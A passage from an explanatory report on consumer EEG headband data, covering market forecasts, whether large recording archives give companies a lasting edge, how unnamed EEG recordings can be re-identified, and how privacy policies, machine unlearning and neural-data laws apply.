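Forecasts of the neurotechnology market are even less useful for valuing recordings. The Open Knowledge Foundation cites an estimate by the research firm Fortune Business Insights that the sector will reach $960.8 million by 2034. Other forecasts for neurotechnology are in the tens of billions of dollars, largely because the term can cover very different products.

The lower sales forecast can't cover the whole industry. The Centre for Future Generations puts investment in neurotechnology at €2 billion in 2024, up from €582 million in 2022. The 2024 figure is about twice the annual sales forecast for 2034. Manufacturers already sell several billion dollars' worth of implanted nerve and brain stimulators a year. An estimate below $1 billion probably covers a narrow category such as brain–computer interfaces, while one that includes stimulators and hospital equipment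 would be much higher, even with no growth.

Forecasters also have to decide how to count products with several functions. If a company sold a million pairs of $500 headphones, each containing $50 of EEG equipment, one forecaster could count $500 million in neurotechnology sales and another could count $50 million. Subscriptions and software raise the same problem.

These forecasts estimate what customers will spend on products and services, not what their recordings are worth. A company could sell many headbands and never train a useful model, or sell headbands at a loss and earn most of its income from a model.

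### Whether a large archive is a lasting advantage

Some investors expect private EEG datasets to protect their owners from competition. Kaleida Capital's *Foundation Models for the Brain* argues that public datasets are often inconsistent in their labels, recording methods and documentation. A company with good, well-labelled recordings of the same people over time may therefore have an advantage over competitors that rely on public data. Kaleida invests in this field, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but inconsistent labels do make public datasets harder to combine.

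Conduit's experience gives some support to the case for collecting data at scale. After 4,000 to 5,000 hours, its model began to work across people, booths and setups, and careful noise reduction became less important. Staff said the model worked on new users only once the collection included more than 500 people. They also saw no sign that more data would stop helping. These are the company's own observations, and they concern decoding language, a much harder task than scoring sleep.

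Old recordings may also become more valuable as methods improve. Nita Farahany, a Duke University law professor who studies neurotechnology, told Hunterbrook that AI can now find information in signals that people once dismissed as noise, including in old recordings if the company kept the raw data. A company that stored only sleep stages and focus scores could not reanalyze its old recordings this way.

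The opposing view is that devices, labels and clinical validation matter more than the number of hours. Validation means showing that a model's output agrees with an accepted medical measurement or predicts what happens to patients. Bitbrain's small network, trained on labelled nights from its own headband, identified sleep stages in those recordings better than SleepFM, which was pretrained on far more data. In the NeuroAtlas tests, EEG foundation models did not consistently beat general models for data that change over time. If a model that wasn't built for EEG can do as well, owning more EEG gives a company little protection from competitors.

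Emotiv's spending suggests that it wants other kinds of brain data as well as more headset recordings. MedTech Spectrum's *MYndspan secures strategic investment from EMOTIV to advance consumer brain health technology* reports that Emotiv invested in MYndspan, which measures the brain's magnetic fields using magnetoencephalography (MEG). Emotiv plans to combine MYndspan's MEG-based markers of brain health with data from its own earbuds. MEG locates brain activity more precisely than EEG, so it could provide a better reference for what the earbuds are meant to detect.

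A lead in hours recorded could also disappear quickly if a much larger company entered the market. If Apple released AirPods with the EEG sensors it has patented, and a million people let it record them for an hour a day, it would collect 16.7 million hours in 17 days. Those recordings would end any advantage that depended on having the most EEG data, but they wouldn't replace Interaxon's sleep data, because they would come from the ears of people who are mostly awake.

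Overall, the evidence suggests that hours of recordings alone are a weak advantage, especially for sleep staging, where a few thousand seem to be enough. Recordings that follow the same person for years are a stronger advantage, because a competitor with enough money could record millions of nights next year but could not go back and record how someone's sleep changed over the past five years. Interaxon has such recordings for some customers, though a drug company would also want to know their diagnoses and treatments.

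## Identifiability, consent and law as limits on using the data

Interaxon and Emotiv already hold their customers' recordings, so the main limits on further use are the law and the companies' own promises. Most privacy laws protect only data about an identifiable person, so a company that removes names before training can argue that those laws no longer apply. How strong that argument is depends on whether anyone could still work out whose recording it is.

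### Matching a recording to a person

To identify who an unnamed recording came from, someone needs a second recording from a known person, such as a hospital EEG. A neural network, usually trained by contrastive learning, converts each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings from the same person. The software reports a match if the distance between the two lists is below a chosen threshold.

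Early tests on small groups identified people from their EEG with high accuracy. Tech Times UK cites a 2018 study at Korea University in which a method using resting EEG identified 17 people with an average accuracy of 88.4%. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, so resting EEG differs between people. But picking someone out of 17 people is far easier than out of thousands.

Many early researchers also trained and tested their systems on recordings from the same day. *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication* (2017) criticises this practice, which can inflate accuracy as it does for mental-state models. Results over longer gaps vary. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* (2020) cites a system that was still about 91.4% accurate after 16 months, while *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals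 and Generative AI* (2025) notes that performance can drop within days.

*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) provides the best evidence on both long gaps and few electrodes. The researchers used 6,007 sessions from 345 people who had memorised words while wearing medical-grade caps. They trained a network on 230 of these people and tested it on 100 others. To imitate consumer headsets, they kept only the electrodes at the positions those headsets use.

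The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Electrodes | One second of EEG | Four seconds | Four seconds, two reference sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 positions | 10.3% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Emotiv Epoc X (14) | 13.4% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Muse 2 (4) | 18.2% | 13.1% | 6.4% |

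The figures in the last column are lower partly because they cover only the first session after the reference sessions, while the other columns include sessions years later. With all the electrodes and one second of EEG, the error rate rose from 6.7% after a day to 14.3% after a year.

These figures are for checking one recording against one person, and searching a large archive is much harder. At a 6.4% error rate, a search of 500,000 people, about the number of members Muse reports, would produce about 32,000 false matches. A stricter threshold could cut false matches to one in 1,000 people, or about 500 in total. But at that threshold, even the 93-electrode system missed the right person half the time when given four seconds of EEG.

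Metadata such as age and sex can narrow the search. If the 500,000 people were spread evenly across 60 one-year age groups and two sexes, knowing a person's age and sex would leave about 4,200 candidates and roughly 270 false matches. Country and usual bedtime would narrow the search further. A recording without a name is therefore much safer if the company also removes the metadata or makes it less precise.

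No one yet knows how well people could be identified from real Muse recordings. Dry electrodes would add noise that Fallahi and colleagues' simulation did not include, and their volunteers were awake. But a night of sleep provides thousands of times more data than four seconds. More data helped in their experiment, with diminishing returns. At 93 electrodes, going from one second to four lowered the error by four percentage points, and going from four to 32 lowered it by less than two.

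Matching across devices may be harder still. Fallahi and colleagues compared recordings from two types of cap when few people in the training data had worn both. The error was 39% to 44%, not far from chance. Someone who has a patient's hospital EEG might therefore struggle to find that patient in an archive of headband recordings.

Interaxon, which owns the archive, is much better placed than an outsider to identify people from it. Fallahi and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as they trained on more people, and estimated that 2,000 to 16,000 people might be enough to approach industry standards for biometric systems. Interaxon has repeated sessions from many more people than that. Its staff have also described using participant-level contrastive learning, which is close to how researchers train a system to recognise people. There is no sign that Interaxon has used its model to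 identify anyone, but a model built for other purposes could acquire much of the same ability.

### Protecting the recordings with noise

*Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026), from the University of South-Eastern Norway, argues that removing names is not enough to anonymize EEG data, and articles about the Science investigation cite it for that warning. The paper tests a possible remedy on 122 hospital recordings from 17 patients, but does not try to identify anyone.

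The remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about one person from the released data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's data, and let M be the procedure that adds the noise. For any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Ignoring δ, replacing one patient's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7 if ε is 1. If ε is 20, the limit is about 485 million, which gives hardly any protection.

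Sadiq and Toorani summarised each patient's EEG with 363 numbers and added noise to them. Even with the privacy parameter ε at 20, which guarantees almost no privacy, the noise destroyed nearly all the useful information. The correlation between the noisy numbers and the originals was only 0.07.

This result is less discouraging for model training because the researchers released a separate set of numbers for each patient, so the noise had to hide everything distinctive about that patient. A company can instead limit each customer's effect on the training updates and add noise to the combined result, which the noise distorts less when there are many customers. This protects people from what others could extract from the model, but the original archive remains as identifiable as before.

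*Task Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking* (2026) describes methods that remove identifying information from EEG while keeping the information needed for one task. Such methods suit sleep staging better than a foundation model, whose developers want to keep information for tasks they have not yet chosen. The paper also notes that EEG can carry signs of emotional state and mental health, so a recording linked to a person could reveal more than how they sleep.

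### How Interaxon and Emotiv changed their policies

Interaxon's privacy policy did not disclose that customers' recordings could be used to train AI until Science asked about it. Nadia Kumentas, the company's chief marketing officer, then said, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." According to Bradbury, the policy now states that Interaxon uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models, which informs customers but does not in itself ask for their permission.

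許 reports that Emotiv now uses customers' de-identified neural data for training only if they opt in. The article does not mention whether Emotiv also sought consent from the people whose recordings it had already used, or retrained its model without those recordings.

The change is large compared with Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that July. The policy classified EEG as non-personal information because, on its own, it "does not and cannot identify you". By accepting the licence agreement, customers let the company use their EEG for research and to improve its services. Some apps offered an opt-out, but customers who used it lost some features.

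Emotiv's claim that EEG data "cannot" identify a person was too strong, because Fallahi and colleagues' results for Emotiv's electrode positions, though simulated, are far better than chance. Emotiv also classified age, country of birth, education, handedness and musical ability as non-personal, although a combination of such details can identify someone.

Under the same policy, Emotiv labelled each customer's EEG with a random number, and only the user account linked that number to a name. If a customer deleted the account, Emotiv destroyed the link but could keep the EEG. Without the link, the recordings are harder to identify, but the company also can't find them if the former customer later wants them deleted.

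Other makers also rely on de-identification. Neurable says that it trains on "ethically-sourced, consented, de-identified neurodata" and that it does not sell brain data. In an August 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company reserved the right to share de-identified data with third parties for business purposes. The two statements are compatible, since sharing need not involve a sale, but a customer who read only the first might not expect the company to share data.

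### Why deleting a recording does not change the model

Deleting a recording from the archive does not change a model already trained on it. During training, each recording slightly changes many of the model's values, and later recordings change the same values again. No single part of the model holds one customer's contribution, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

The surest way to remove a customer's contribution is to retrain the model from scratch without that customer's data. Bradbury calls removing the influence of data after training extremely difficult, and retraining the largest language models would be very expensive. Retraining is more realistic for EEG because most published EEG models have millions of parameters, not hundreds of billions. If Interaxon's model is of similar size, the company could collect deletion requests and retrain every few months.

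Developers can reduce retraining by planning for deletions. For instance, they could divide customers into ten groups, train a separate model on each and average the results. Deleting one customer's data would then require retraining only one model. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the customers, which may make it less accurate.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it does worse on the deleted recordings, then trains it briefly on the remaining ones to repair any damage. The developer can check the result by comparing the model's errors on the deleted recordings with its errors on similar recordings it never trained on. If the model does noticeably better on the deleted ones, some of their influence remains. But passing this test does not prove that the influence is gone, because a more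 sensitive test might detect it.

A regulator can avoid the problem by ordering the company to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done in several settlements. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition algorithms developed with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

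A case against a headband maker might be harder. Everalbum had made statements that the FTC considered false, whereas Interaxon's policy did not mention AI training. An omission can still be deceptive if the missing information would matter to customers, and Kumentas's statement suggests that Interaxon thinks it would. The FTC also warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow new uses of data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Interaxon's new wording may therefore protect the company better for future recordings than for the 50,000 hours it has already used.

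### Which laws apply to de-identified recordings

The laws on neural data differ most in how they treat recordings without names.

| Law or ruling | What it does | Does it apply to de-identified training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Requires consent to collect or use neural data | No |
| California, 2024 | Lets people restrict some uses of neural data | No |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Requires consent to process neural data | No |
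| Montana, 2025 | Requires separate consent for secondary uses | Unclear |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Bans unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if the company treated customers unfairly or misled them |
| MIND Act (proposed) | Would order the FTC to study neural data | Not directly |
| European Union's GDPR | Requires a legal basis for using personal data | Yes, unless the data is truly anonymous |
| Chile's Supreme Court, 2023 | Ordered Emotiv to delete one customer's data | Yes, in that case |

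The three "no" answers depend on a strict definition of de-identified data. In California, Colorado and Connecticut, data qualifies only if nobody can reasonably link it to a person. The company must also promise publicly not to re-identify it and bind anyone who receives it to the same rule. Removing names and email addresses may not be enough, especially if the company can still trace a recording to a customer's account.

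State laws have gaps even for recordings with names attached. Colorado's definition refers to data used for identification, so most commentators think it excludes neural data used for other purposes (Mathews, 2025, *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*). A headband that only tracks sleep could then fall outside the law. Where the law applies, a customer who withdraws consent cannot insist on deletion, because the company may de-identify the data instead.

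California's law gives people a right to opt out, which is weaker than requiring their consent, and the right applies only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics about them. Connecticut requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. An EEG foundation model is not a language model, so a headband maker that trains one might not have to disclose it under that rule.

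Montana's rule would be the strictest for AI training because it requires companies to get separate consent to use neural data beyond its primary purpose. But legislators added the rule to a genetic privacy law, and Mathews finds it unclear whether it covers companies that do no genetic testing. Vermont joined these states in 2026 with a law recognising a right to neural data privacy, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law contains no means of enforcement.

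There is no comparable federal law. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, generally does not cover companies that sell devices directly to consumers. The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in 2025, would give the FTC $10 million and a year to look for gaps in the law, so it would not restrict training by itself. By May 2026 the bill had not advanced, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected no progress in an election year. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

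European law is broader because it treats data as personal for as long as someone has a reasonable means of identifying the person. In the 2025 SRB/Deloitte case, the EU's highest court held that whether data is personal can differ between the company that removed the names and one that later receives the data. AesirX, a privacy software vendor, says this depends on whether the recipient could realistically re-identify anyone. A headband maker that keeps a link to customers' accounts would therefore still hold personal data, even if a buyer of the same recordings might not.

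European law may also apply to the model itself. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could order a company to erase a model that was trained unlawfully. No regulator is known to have applied this to an EEG model.

虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) notes that Chile was the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain data. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset and sued the company for storing his recordings. Emotiv argued that it had separated the EEG from his identity. In August 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that using the data for research still required his express consent and ordered the company to delete it.

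The Chilean court rejected the argument that removing a name makes consent unnecessary. However, court decisions in Chile bind only the parties to the case, and this case concerned stored recordings, not a model trained on them. In its July 2025 policy, Emotiv still reserved the right to keep other customers' EEG after they deleted their accounts.

### The arguments for and against pooling the data

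The companies mainly argue that pooled recordings produce benefits no customer could get alone. Muse says its collection allows insights "that were previously only available in a lab". The age study by Banville and colleagues gives this claim some support. Neurable adds that it uses the data only to improve its products for users. It also says that EEG cannot reveal private thoughts, which is accurate for current consumer devices.

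Critics reply that customers cannot judge what they are agreeing to. Neurosity, a headset maker, argues that people who share their EEG today also expose whatever future AI can extract from it. This is a good argument against permanent, open-ended permission, but it is less persuasive against narrow permission, such as consent to train a sleep-staging model for two years, after which the company would have to ask again.

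In 2025, the senators behind the MIND Act asked the FTC to investigate neurotechnology companies. One of them, Chuck Schumer, complained of "vague policies and zero transparency", according to ZME Science. The Neurorights Foundation's 2024 review supports that complaint, since 60% of the companies it reviewed gave customers no information specifically about neural data. 虎嗅网 reports that the review also found two companies already selling brain data. Because the review examined companies' published documents, this probably means that the two companies' policies allowed sales, not that anyone traced a sale.

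Some critics doubt that consent can solve the problem. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, a group that advises the European Commission, argues that governments should regulate the whole system of devices, models and business practices, not just each person's data. After all, a finished model can be used on people who never contributed a recording. Other scholars would give companies a legal duty to act in their users' interests, whatever the terms of service allow. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that this would conflict with the duties directors owe to shareholders.

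Researchers worry that laws written for headband companies will also restrict science. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for rules based on how people use brain data, which would protect basic research. Such rules could, for example, forbid an insurer from inferring dementia risk from a customer's sleep recordings but let a university study the same recordings. They would also avoid much of the dispute over whether a recording is identifiable. Their weakness is that a regulator has to find out what a company is doing with its data, and in Interaxon's case it took journalists to bring the training to public attention.

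Requiring consent need not leave Interaxon short of data. If the customers who agreed had recorded only 1% of its 16.7 million hours, the company would have about 167,000 hours, more than three times what it reportedly used. Those customers might, for example, be younger or more enthusiastic about technology than the rest, so Interaxon would have to check that the model worked equally well for everyone else.
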